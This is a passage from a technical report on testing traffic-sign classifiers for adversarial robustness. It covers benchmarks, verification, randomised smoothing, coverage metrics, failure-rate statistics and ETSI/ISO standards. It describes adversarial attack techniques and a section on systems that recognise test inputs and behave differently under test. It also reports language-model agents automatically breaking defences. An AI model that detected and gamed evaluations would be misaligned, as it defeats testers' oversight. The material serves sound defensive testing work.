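For a classifier that distinguishes 43 traffic signs, AutoAttack's targeted searches cover only nine of the 42 wrong labels. It picks the nine that score highest on the original picture, which may not include "priority road" for a stop sign. A tester worried about that mistake should add the label as a target.

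### What RobustBench shows

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models mainly by their results under AutoAttack. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that they admit only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder.

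These were the leading entries in copies of the lists, the main one stored in April 2026:

| Data set | Norm and budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |

An ordinary network on the first list has 94.8% accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.0% robust accuracy, so the field has made progress, although the newest entries on that list date from 2024. Changes that people would hardly notice can still fool even the top network on at least a fifth of the pictures.

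The lists also record what happens when someone adapts an attack to an entry. Four entries start from another model and change how it processes the picture, three of them with an operator named MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside the network:

| Change to the base model | Base model | Changed model, AutoAttack | Changed model, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
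| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 model | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Extra "neural ODE" block, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

All four changes looked like improvements under AutoAttack, but each left the model scoring below its base once the attack was adapted to the defence. For MeanSparse, the testers used BPDA. For the neural ODE block, they simply computed adversarial examples on the base model and tried them on the changed one. Part of the drop may come from the extra effort, since the base models may not have been attacked as hard, and a loss of 0.4 or 0.6 points means little, but the apparent gains still disappeared.

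For most other entries, the best known figure is the same as AutoAttack's. Either AutoAttack is hard to beat on those models, or nobody has seriously tried. Researchers are also slow to adopt corrected figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% as the result of the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

### Criticism of the benchmark

AutoAttack has held up fairly well under the L∞ norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran a large pool of newer attacks on 30 defended models and kept the smallest harmful change that any of them found for each picture. Over the whole range of L∞ budgets, AutoAttack removed between 98.3% and 99.9% as much accuracy as this combined result. Under L2, the figure fell to 93.7% for one model. The comparison can include only existing attacks, so the distance to the true worst case remains unknown.

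They object mainly to testing at a single budget. One model can rank ahead of another at 8/255 and behind it at 12/255, which a ranking at one budget doesn't show. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change can produce this curve in one run. They also note that the available benchmarks do not cover changes to a few pixels (L0), the norm that best represents a speck of dirt on the lens.

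The ranking is also a poor guide to training methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the entries differ in network design, training effort and use of synthetic images. The CIFAR-10 leader was trained with 300 million synthetic images, so a car maker that copied only its training algorithm should not expect to reach 73.7%.

A high score against adversarial attacks also does not show that a network will work in bad weather. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues with 1,000 pictures in heavy simulated fog, an ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist L∞ attacks labelled 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Such training does help on average across many kinds of disturbance, but a sign classifier that has to work in fog needs to be tested in fog. Robust models are also less accurate on clean pictures. Bunzel puts the average loss on CIFAR-10 at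 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Some attacks fail because of software faults. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best known result. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A laboratory using the second library would have passed fragile models without intending to mislead.

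### A checklist for a credible test

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in 2019 which, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises them, ask for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and a check that the attacks have converged. With the failures above in mind, a test report on a sign classifier should cover at least these points:

1. The threat model, fixed before testing: what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and which wrong labels count as a failure.
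2. The norm, the budget and the pixel scale, with results at several budgets including zero.
3. The attacks, with their steps, restarts, library and version. At least one should work without gradients, and a picture should count as robust only if every attack fails on it.
4. Evidence of convergence. If doubling the steps or restarts still lowers the accuracy, the search has not finished.
5. An adaptive attack by someone who understands the defence and did not build it, plus adversarial examples computed on the model without the defence.
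6. Sanity checks. With an L∞ budget of half the pixel range, accuracy should drop to almost nothing. A larger budget should never raise it, and many small steps should do at least as well as a single one. The same code should also reproduce a published result on a model that others have already broken.

The adaptive attack takes the most resources, and it is the test developers are least suited to run on their own work. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines overestimated the robustness of their defenses.

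Breaking a defence may be taking less effort. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, gave language-model agents the code of published defences and asked them to break them. The best agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises, and *AutoAdvExBench* lists several whose accuracy fell from 93% to below 1%. Talluri cites success rates on real research code of 13% for the same agent and 21% for another. The agents used models from early 2025, so the figures for real code probably understate what an attacker or a tester can automate now.

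### Proofs and the lower bound

Formal verification supplies the 410 in the opening example. A verifier calculates limits on the scores that hold for every change within the budget, rather than trying changes one at a time. If those limits show that the correct label's score always stays above the others, the verifier has proved that no future attack within that budget can make the model mislabel the picture.

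The simplest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. Suppose a network has two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5, and each can change by up to 0.1. One neuron adds the inputs, so its output lies between 1.3 and 1.7. The other subtracts the second input from the first, so its output lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The final score is the first neuron's output minus twice the second's, and a positive score means "stop". The lowest score that these ranges allow is 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1, so the method fails to prove that the result is always "stop".

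The picture is still safe, because the score equals three times the second input minus the first, and its true minimum is 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1, which is above zero. A proof, like an attack, can fail because of the method used. This one failed because separate ranges ignore the shared inputs, as in the earlier comparison of two networks.

More exact methods split the problem into cases. In the most common type of network, a neuron passes on a positive value and turns a negative one into zero. If input changes within the budget could make that value either positive or negative, the verifier may have to examine both cases. Thirty such neurons can produce about a billion combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but the difficulty grows quickly as the network and the budget get larger.

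The limit depends heavily on how the developers trained the network, so no single number of neurons marks it. When they train the network to make proofs easy, the proved lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound from attacks can be nearly equal. For one network that reads handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a proved robust accuracy of 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. On colour photographs, this kind of training greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. RobustBench lists a network with 32.24% proved robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack at 8/255, but the network labels only 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

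That network has five layers. The top network on the same list has 94 layers and no proved figure. The comparison tools described earlier handled networks about as large as the five-layer one. A proof for individual pictures may therefore be feasible for a small sign classifier, but a tester should expect only an upper bound for a large detector.

A proof of robustness holds only around the pictures it started from. ETSI calls this local robustness. Global robustness would have to hold around every valid input, which ETSI notes can be computationally infeasible to verify for large networks. The verifier can also be wrong. Talluri mentions a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers, so a safety argument that relies on a proof also needs some evidence that the verifier is correct.

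### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, gives a weaker guarantee but works for a network of any size. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most frequent label. A small change to the original picture barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot change the output when a large majority of the copies receive the same label.

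If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, the label cannot change within this L2 distance:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. If σ = 0.25 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the system can only estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100 copies and the same confidence, the radius shrinks to 0.38.

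For a 32-by-32 colour picture, an L2 radius of 0.62 covers every change of up to about 2.8/255 per value, roughly a third of the usual L∞ budget. The noise also makes pictures harder to classify, which lowers accuracy. The guarantee applies to the whole voting procedure, so the car has to run it while driving. At 30 frames a second and 1,000 copies per sign, the car must make 30,000 classifications a second for each sign.

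### Systems that recognise the test

Every result so far depends on the model behaving in the test as it would on the road, which is why ETSI warns about systems that recognise the test examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in this way, using software in its diesel cars that detected the test cycle and reduced emissions only then.

It is easy to cheat on a fixed set of test pictures. Software can store a 32-byte fingerprint of each of 10,000 published pictures in 320 kilobytes and use it to look up the right label. This can also happen by accident. If a developer adds the published pictures to the training data, the network may learn those pictures without becoming more robust. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step examples was an accidental case, since it resisted only the attack used to train it.

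This is a drawback of a database of adversarial examples, an approach ETSI considers justifiable. Such a database is easy to reuse and good for catching old faults that return, but it becomes less useful as a criterion for passing from the day it is published.

AutoAttack computes new examples for each model, so memorising pictures does not help. But its four attacks are public and fixed, so developers can tune a defence, knowingly or not, until all four fail. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive evaluations partly to counter this. A detector might also learn to spot the attacks' typical traces. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack alters pictures so strongly that they are easy to detect. Rejecting such pictures is a legitimate defence if the car also does it on the road, but then the tester has to attack the detector and the classifier together.

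Fresh tests are harder to recognize. A laboratory can photograph new signs, draw new random starting points or vary the budget a little, then compare the score with that on the published set. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of 500 published adversarial pictures right and 90% of 500 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so the laboratory should suspect that the model has learned the published set. The comparison is fair only if the laboratory makes the new pictures in the same way as the old ones, on the same surrogate models and with the same budget. Otherwise the new pictures may be harder to classify.

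Keeping some tests secret goes further, but a manufacturer who fails a secret test cannot check whether the laboratory made a mistake. As a compromise, the laboratory can publish the procedure in advance, withhold the pictures and random seeds until the verdict, then release them and draw new ones for the next product. It should also test the production unit and scatter the altered pictures through ordinary camera footage, to make the test as hard as possible for the software to detect.

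## How much testing is enough

A laboratory that draws fresh test pictures for every product still has to decide how many to use. For ordinary software, developers often look at code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Tests miss faults in lines they never run, so low coverage reveals a gap in the testing.

A neural network uses the same lines of code to multiply and add numbers for every picture. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of their 15 models, which executed 100% of the code every time. Code coverage doesn't measure what a model has learned, which is stored in its weights.

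### Coverage inside the network

Researchers therefore count what the neurons do. For each picture, a neuron outputs a number called its activation. The table shows a network of four neurons and three test pictures. A neuron's training range runs from its lowest to its highest activation on the training pictures.

| Neuron | Training range | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
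| A | 0 to 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 to 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test picture. Suppose a network has four neurons, A, B, C and D. If all but D exceed a threshold of 0, coverage is 75%. If only A and C exceed a threshold of 3, coverage at that threshold is 50%.

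For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the test pictures reach. With k = 4, the pictures reach three sections for neuron A, two for B, and one each for C and D, for a total of 7 out of 16, or 44%. C's activation of 5 does not count because it lies outside C's training range.

Boundary coverage counts only activations outside the training range. Each neuron's range has an upper and a lower end, so C's 5 covers 1 of 8 ends, or 12.5%. In many networks, neurons never output less than zero. If each neuron has output zero for at least one training picture, no test can produce an activation below the range, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

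Neuron coverage depends heavily on the settings used to measure it, so a coverage figure is of little use without its threshold. Pei and colleagues' ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75, after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100%.

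### An error in ETSI's formula

ETSI TR 104 066 defines neuron coverage differently:

NCov(T, t) = |{n : φ(n, x) > t for all x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and φ(n, x) is the activation of neuron n for input x. The accompanying text also requires the activation to exceed the threshold for all test inputs. In the example, only neuron A does so, and coverage is 25% instead of 75%. The two readings move apart as the tester adds pictures:

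| Pictures in the test set | Active for at least one | Active for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 1, 2, 3 and a picture that activates only D | 100% | 0% |

ETSI cites the DeepXplore paper by Pei and colleagues, which has the same "for all". But elsewhere the paper counts a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold "for at least one input", and the algorithm records which neurons have been activated so that it can pick one that is still inactive. The results fit only this second reading. Ten pictures of digits covered 25.7% to 33.1% of the neurons in three networks, while the complete test set of 10,000 covered 57.7% to 83.6%. If a neuron had to be active for every picture, the complete set could not have covered more neurons than ten pictures taken from it.

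*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reprints the mistaken "for all" formula, whereas *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses "there exists". ETSI's own formulas for k-multisection and boundary coverage also require at least one input. A laboratory that programmed the neuron coverage formula as printed could raise its score by deleting tests but never by adding them.

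Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, consider it a basic requirement that adding tests never lowers coverage. They show that Neural Coverage, a 2023 criterion that measures how widely activations vary, fails this requirement. For example, two tests with activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Neural Coverage's developers had proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In 20 shuffles of one set of pictures, the lowest score was 10.4% below the highest.

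### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how much a test picture differs from the training pictures by comparing their activation traces, which are lists of the activations of chosen neurons. Picture 3 in the example has the trace (1.5, 0, 5, 0).

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so a picture in an empty region scores high. The distance-based version, which needs less computation, is a ratio:

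DSA = distance to the nearest training trace with the same label / distance from that trace to the nearest one with another label

Suppose the nearest training trace with picture 3's label is (1.5, 0, 2, 0), at a distance of 3, and the nearest differently labelled trace to that one is (1.5, 2, 2, 0), at a distance of 2. The score is 3 / 2 = 1.5, so the picture is further from its own class than the two classes are from each other. It would be a good candidate for a person to check, although a picture of an advertising board might score just as high.

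Surprise adequacy has no maximum, so the score alone cannot show how complete the testing is. Testers can turn it into a coverage measure by fixing a range of scores, dividing that range into buckets and counting how many buckets contain at least one test picture. They still have to choose the range and the number of buckets.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

ETSI's scepticism about coverage comes from a study by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each method's adversarial examples, which gave 100 models including the originals. They then compared the models' rankings by coverage and by robustness, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The correlation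 between neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score, explained below, ranged from −0.29 to −0.16, so models with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Retraining on adversarial examples that raised coverage more did not make the models more robust either.

For the first of these comparisons, Dong and colleagues used the same test pictures for every model trained on a data set. The result shows that coverage does not identify robust models, but it provides little evidence about whether someone testing a single model would find more faults with pictures that cover more neurons.

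Harel-Canada and colleagues modified PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack by adding a term that pushes inactive neurons to activate, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight models. Of 64 results, two showed a strong positive relationship between coverage and the attacks' success, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44, the images became less natural as coverage rose. This may partly be because optimizing for a second goal often makes an attack worse at its first, but the same problem applies to anyone who uses coverage to guide an attack.

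Yang and colleagues repeated and extended the study *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020). They retrained models on misclassified pictures that raised coverage, and separately on misclassified pictures that did not. The two sets of retrained models did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures of quality, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.49. PGD and the fast gradient sign method also found significantly more failures than the coverage-guided tool DeepHunter.

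Yet training on examples from the two attacks did not fix the failures that DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's pictures even fell. DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur pictures, which the attacks lack, does not seem to be the whole reason, because the failures also persisted when the researchers restricted it to changing pixel values. A tester who drops a tool like DeepHunter because attacks find more failures may miss failures of a different kind.

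These studies rely heavily on altered pictures. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tested five networks on natural pictures from four data sets. They grouped similar misclassified pictures and counted each group as one fault, so that near-identical errors would not inflate the count. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults. Earlier reports of success may be due mainly to the adversarial search that produced the tests, as *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues.

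### Coverage as a guide to variety

Defenders of coverage can reply that it is meant to spread tests out. Kim and colleagues argue that a test set made only of adversarial images may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested. By that argument, coverage has some value even if it correlates weakly with fault finding, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call it useless either.

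Pei and colleagues offer some evidence for this use. In a network with 268 neurons, two pictures of the same digit shared on average 74 of about 84 active neurons, while two pictures of different digits shared 46, so new kinds of input tend to activate new neurons. The neuron term in DeepXplore made its disagreements more varied while raising coverage by little more than one percentage point. But Pei and colleagues measured variety as the distance between each generated picture and its own seed, so a search that only brightened every picture more strongly would have scored well.

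Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that coverage did not correlate with diversity on natural pictures. They recommend measuring diversity directly. A separate, publicly available network turns each picture into a list of features, and the geometric diversity of a set is:

G = det(V · Vᵀ)

The rows of V are the feature lists, and G is the squared volume they span. Two pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a G of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give only 0.01. G correlated with the number of faults, and computing it requires no access to the model under test. However, a duplicate picture reduces G to zero, so testers can use it to compare test sets of the same size but not to decide when to stop testing.

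For a sign classifier, low coverage is probably more informative than high coverage. If a neuron activates on some training pictures but never during the test, the tester can look up those pictures and may find that the test set contains no signs at night. A score of 95% gives the tester nothing similar to investigate. ETSI advises against using coverage metrics alone because they are not sufficient to make a network more robust.

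### Robustness measures as stop criteria

ETSI suggests stopping when a measure of robustness reaches the tester's goal, but it does not specify a value for that goal. The draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 also covers thresholds.

One such measure is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function can rise or fall. It is the smallest L for which this holds for every pair of inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

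The earlier score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ has L = 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 under the L∞ norm. An input with a score of 0.3 keeps its label under any change smaller than 0.3 / 6 = 0.05, the same budget the attack needed.

The usual way to calculate L for a network is to find the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron in each layer, then multiply these sums together. For the earlier network with two inputs, this gives 2 × 3 = 6, but the score near the tested input is 3x₂ − x₁, which has a true constant of 4. If the calculation overstates the slope by half at each of ten layers, the product is about 58 times too large. ETSI says the constant is in general independent of the number of layers, which is hard to reconcile with a calculation that multiplies one factor per layer. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 also multiplies L by 100 without changing any label, so a limit on L is meaningful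 only if the tester compares it with the gaps between scores.

CLEVER estimates the smallest change to a given picture that could alter its label. It samples random points around the picture, measures how steeply the gap between the model's scores for two labels changes at each point, and uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope nearby. The CLEVER score is the gap at the original picture divided by that slope, so a gap of 0.5 and a slope of 10 give a score of 0.05.

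ETSI presents the score as a lower bound on the change needed to flip the label, but an estimate from samples cannot guarantee that. If the steep part fills 0.1% of the region, 1,000 random points have a 37% chance of missing it. Gradient masking causes a worse failure. In the earlier model that rounds its inputs, the slope is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER would report the picture as safe across the whole region it searched, even though a change of 0.06 flips the label. Ian Goodfellow raised this objection in 2018, and CLEVER's developers proposed to repair the score with BPDA, the workaround that attackers use. That repair requires the tester to know that masking is present. CLEVER can also be slow, and Dong and colleagues needed 12 hours on a graphics processor for one large network.

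Local robustness is easier to turn into a goal. A tester could require it for 95% of 1,000 new sign pictures at an L∞ distance of 2/255, then use attacks to find an upper limit on the share of pictures that meet it and proofs to find a lower limit. Global robustness requires the scores of any two inputs within a distance δ of each other to differ by at most ε. It cannot require equal labels instead, because two almost identical pictures on either side of a decision boundary always get different labels.

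### What a run without failures proves

Testers cannot tell from any of these measures how often the classifier will fail on the road. They need a random sample of the situations the car will encounter to estimate that rate.

Suppose the classifier fails on a share p of all signs. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, for large n:

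p ≈ 3 / n

After n tests without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the tester needs about 47,000. Even a perfect result on the 12,630 German test pictures would support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 4,200.

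The tests must be independent, but camera frames showing the same sign are not. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, possibly of only a few dozen signs. The tester should count signs rather than frames and include signs from different places and weather conditions. The sample must match the intended use, since tests on 30,000 signs in Spanish sunshine don't support a claim about Finnish winters. The model must also stay unchanged. If developers retrain it after a failure and run the same 30,000 tests again, they have fitted the model to the test, and a run without failures no longer supports the claim.

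### Why adversarial examples do not count

A tester cannot include adversarial examples in this calculation, because attacks search for difficult inputs. If PGD fools the classifier on 98 of 100 pictures, the failure rate on the road isn't 98%, because a camera will almost never record the exact noise that PGD added. Thirty thousand failed attacks also don't show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, since the attacks may have been weak, or the classifier may fail in conditions they didn't cover, such as fog. For the same reasons, a tester cannot include pictures selected because two models disagreed on them.

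A tester can still use the formula to describe an attack. If a laboratory draws 3,000 signs at random, runs the same attack with the same budget on each, and never succeeds, it can say with 95% confidence that this attack would succeed on fewer than one such sign in 1,000. The result does not extend to other attacks or budgets.

### Sampling rare events

Rare-event sampling concentrates on difficult conditions but keeps track of how rare they are. In importance sampling, the tester draws situations from a distribution q in which difficult ones are common, then weights each failure by how likely the situation really is:

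estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the failures

Suppose one sign in 1,000 is both dirty and in low sun, and the classifier fails on 10% of those signs and on no others. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, so a tester who runs 1,000 random tests would most likely see no failure. If half of the tests instead show dirty signs in low sun, about 50 of them fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

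Only part of the apparent saving of 29,000 tests is real. The other 500 tests, on ordinary signs, produced no failures, but by the 3/n rule this only shows that the failure rate on those signs is below 0.6%, a limit 60 times the estimate. Importance sampling measures a known danger with few tests but does not rule out an unknown one. Its estimate also depends on how common each condition is assumed to be. If one sign in 200 is dirty and in low sun, the true failure rate is five times the estimate.

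Splitting doesn't require a list of dangers in advance. The tester runs 1,000 random situations, keeps the 10% with the smallest gap between the model's two highest scores, creates random variations of these, and repeats the step. Four steps, each keeping one in ten, reach events with a probability of one in 10,000 after about 4,000 runs. The variations have to follow the real distribution of situations, which in practice requires a simulator. The method can also miss failures in which the model is confidently wrong, because it selects for small gaps.

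### The rates that safety functions have to meet

Safety engineers usually state failure limits per hour of operation. The table gives commonly quoted limits from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, and from civil aviation, and the failure-free hours that the 3/n rule would require for each.

| Limit on dangerous failures | Commonly quoted for | Hours without a failure | In years |
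|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | IEC 61508, lowest level | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | IEC 61508, third level | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | IEC 61508, highest level | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | Catastrophic failures of airliners | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Engineers apply such figures mainly to hardware that fails at random, whereas a classifier that misreads a certain sign will probably misread it every time. The figures still give a sense of scale. If a car passes ten stop signs an hour and misreads one in 10,000, it makes an error every 1,000 hours. If every error were dangerous, that rate would be 100 times the limit for the lowest level.

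Other parts of the car can make up some of the difference. If a map or another sensor catches 99 of 100 misread stop signs, the car barely reaches the lowest level. Testers need separate evidence for that 99%, from signs that the classifier misreads, because fog or snow can make the camera and the other sensor fail together.

A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, collects 3 million hours in a month. A monthly software update resets the count to zero unless the developer can show that the old evidence still applies. Someone also has to notice the failures, and a misread sign that causes no accident goes unnoticed. Comparing each car's reading with a map would expose many misreadings, but not those where the map has the same error.

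## What general standards on AI testing say

Standards that apply across industries describe ways to test a model but tend to leave the pass mark to the tester. ETSI TR 104 066 and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, both free to read in full, set no maximum failure rate or minimum robust accuracy. The ETSI report has far more on attacks, while the ISO/IEC draft has more on planning and documenting a test.

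### ETSI's catalogue of attacks

ETSI's technical committee on securing AI published the first version of TR 104 066 (V1.1.1) in July 2024. The 32-page report covers how to design, run and evaluate tests, but not how to plan a test campaign.

ETSI gives differential testing nine sentences, three in the clause on test techniques and six in the clause on oracles. These sentences outline McKeeman's method and mention the gradient search that Pei and colleagues developed. ETSI doesn't explain how to choose a reference, how close two scores must be to count as equal, how to tell which system was wrong, or how to estimate how many errors the comparison misses. A tester would have to get the procedure from McKeeman's paper, which ETSI cites.

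ETSI devotes about eight pages to adversarial attacks. It describes 20 techniques, classing 12 as needing full knowledge of the model and eight as needing none. For each, it explains the idea, rates efficiency and quality, and usually gives a formula.

Several of these techniques compute a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the model misread almost any picture. The best-known version takes a set of pictures one by one, uses DeepFool to find the smallest push towards the decision boundary for each, and adds that push to the shared change. Another version trains a network to generate the change. A third, Fast Feature Fool, needs no training pictures because it looks for a pattern that drives the neurons in every layer to very high outputs. A universal change would suit an attacker who can put something on the camera lens, since the same change has to work for every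 sign the car passes.

ETSI lists the DeepFool version among the attacks that need no knowledge of the model. This seems inconsistent, because DeepFool calculates gradients and ETSI classes DeepFool itself as needing full knowledge. An outside laboratory without the model's weights could run the method only on a surrogate model.

Two other entries describe attacks that keep a change inconspicuous without relying on a small norm. Spatial transformation shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, with a penalty that makes neighbouring pixels move together. The Shadow Attack allows larger changes in colour but penalises those that are uneven or that differ between colour channels, so the result resembles a soft shadow. Its developers designed it to defeat certified defences such as randomised smoothing. A certificate shows that the label is stable around the picture the system received,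 but that picture may already be altered and the label wrong.

ETSI also describes coverage-guided fuzzing, which comes from ordinary software testing. The tester adds random noise to existing pictures and counts a new picture as extra coverage if it lies far enough from its nearest neighbour. A simple oracle for this method is to check whether the model outputs "not a number", the value many programming languages return after an invalid calculation. The tester can detect this error without a label or a reference.

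A tester could not set up most of the attacks from ETSI's text alone. For the basic iterative method, ETSI quotes a rule that sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the budget. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 gives 10 steps. But ETSI doesn't mention the scale, and the only budget it quotes is 0.25, which belongs to a scale of 0 to 1 and gives about a third of a step.

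The catalogue was also dated when it appeared, with no reference newer than June 2021. It has no attacks designed for object detectors or language models, and none designed to be printed as stickers. It describes Auto-PGD, the fast adaptive boundary attack and Square separately but not AutoAttack, which has combined them since 2020.

The report covers testing only at the component level, so a tester can learn from it how to make a sign classifier misread a picture, but not how to check whether the tracker or the map compensates for the error. ETSI also writes that security testing should include the training data, because the data shape the model's behaviour, but all the techniques it describes work on inputs to a finished model.

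TR 104 066 contains no requirements, and ETSI's standard disclaimer offers no guarantee that the text is technically accurate or sufficient. Given the mistake in the neuron coverage formula, a laboratory should check each formula against the paper it came from.

### EN 304 223, a standard with requirements

ETSI later adopted a full European standard on AI security, on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), or EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, except those that academics build purely for research. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

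The 16-page standard sets out 13 principles, arranged from design to the end of a system's life. Principle 9 is "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". ETSI refers readers to two companion documents for the details: TR 104 128, which gives examples of implementation, and TS 104 216, which explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

The standard's 25 references include a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the American standards institute, but not ETSI's catalogue, TR 104 066. A developer could still use the catalogue to do some of the testing under Principle 9.

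The two documents also use different vocabulary. EN 304 223 defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with crafted inputs, and it includes data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. TR 104 066 deals only with inputs to a trained model. A laboratory that ran all 20 techniques in TR 104 066 would therefore cover only some of the attacks that EN 304 223 includes in its definition.

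EN 304 223 is voluntary. It was not written in response to the Commission's request for standards under the AI Act, which went to CEN and CENELEC, so following it does not by itself give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### ISO/IEC's guidelines of 2020

The ISO/IEC documents on testing AI start from general software testing. *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), the ISO/IEC technical report TR 29119-11, belongs to a series on testing any kind of software. Unlike ETSI's report, it uses the name "back-to-back testing" for differential testing. It groups the technique with other black-box methods such as metamorphic testing, and covers adversarial examples in a separate clause on the quality of machine-learning systems.

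Both clauses are short. According to the contents list, the clause on back-to-back testing starts on the same page as the next clause (page 32), and the clause on adversarial examples starts on the same page as four others (page 30).

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, reviewed the report and found it superficial. Its main example was the clause on adversarial examples, which describes the attacks but doesn't explain how to test a system's robustness against them. The institute concluded that the report does not represent the state of the art and that auditors should not ask manufacturers to follow it. The institute has an interest in the matter because it publishes its own free guidelines on the subject, but the page numbers support its complaint about length.

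It also objects to the report's definition of neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as activated if its output is above zero. This makes sense for neurons that turn negative values into zero. But neurons with a sigmoid function, an older design, always output a value between 0 and 1, so a single picture would give 100% coverage.

The institute's criticism of the oracle problem is less convincing. It argues that a manufacturer has to know the right answer for every test picture, because people label the pictures beforehand. That is true of a labelled test set, but not of unlabelled camera footage, where back-to-back testing is most useful.

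### The 42119 series

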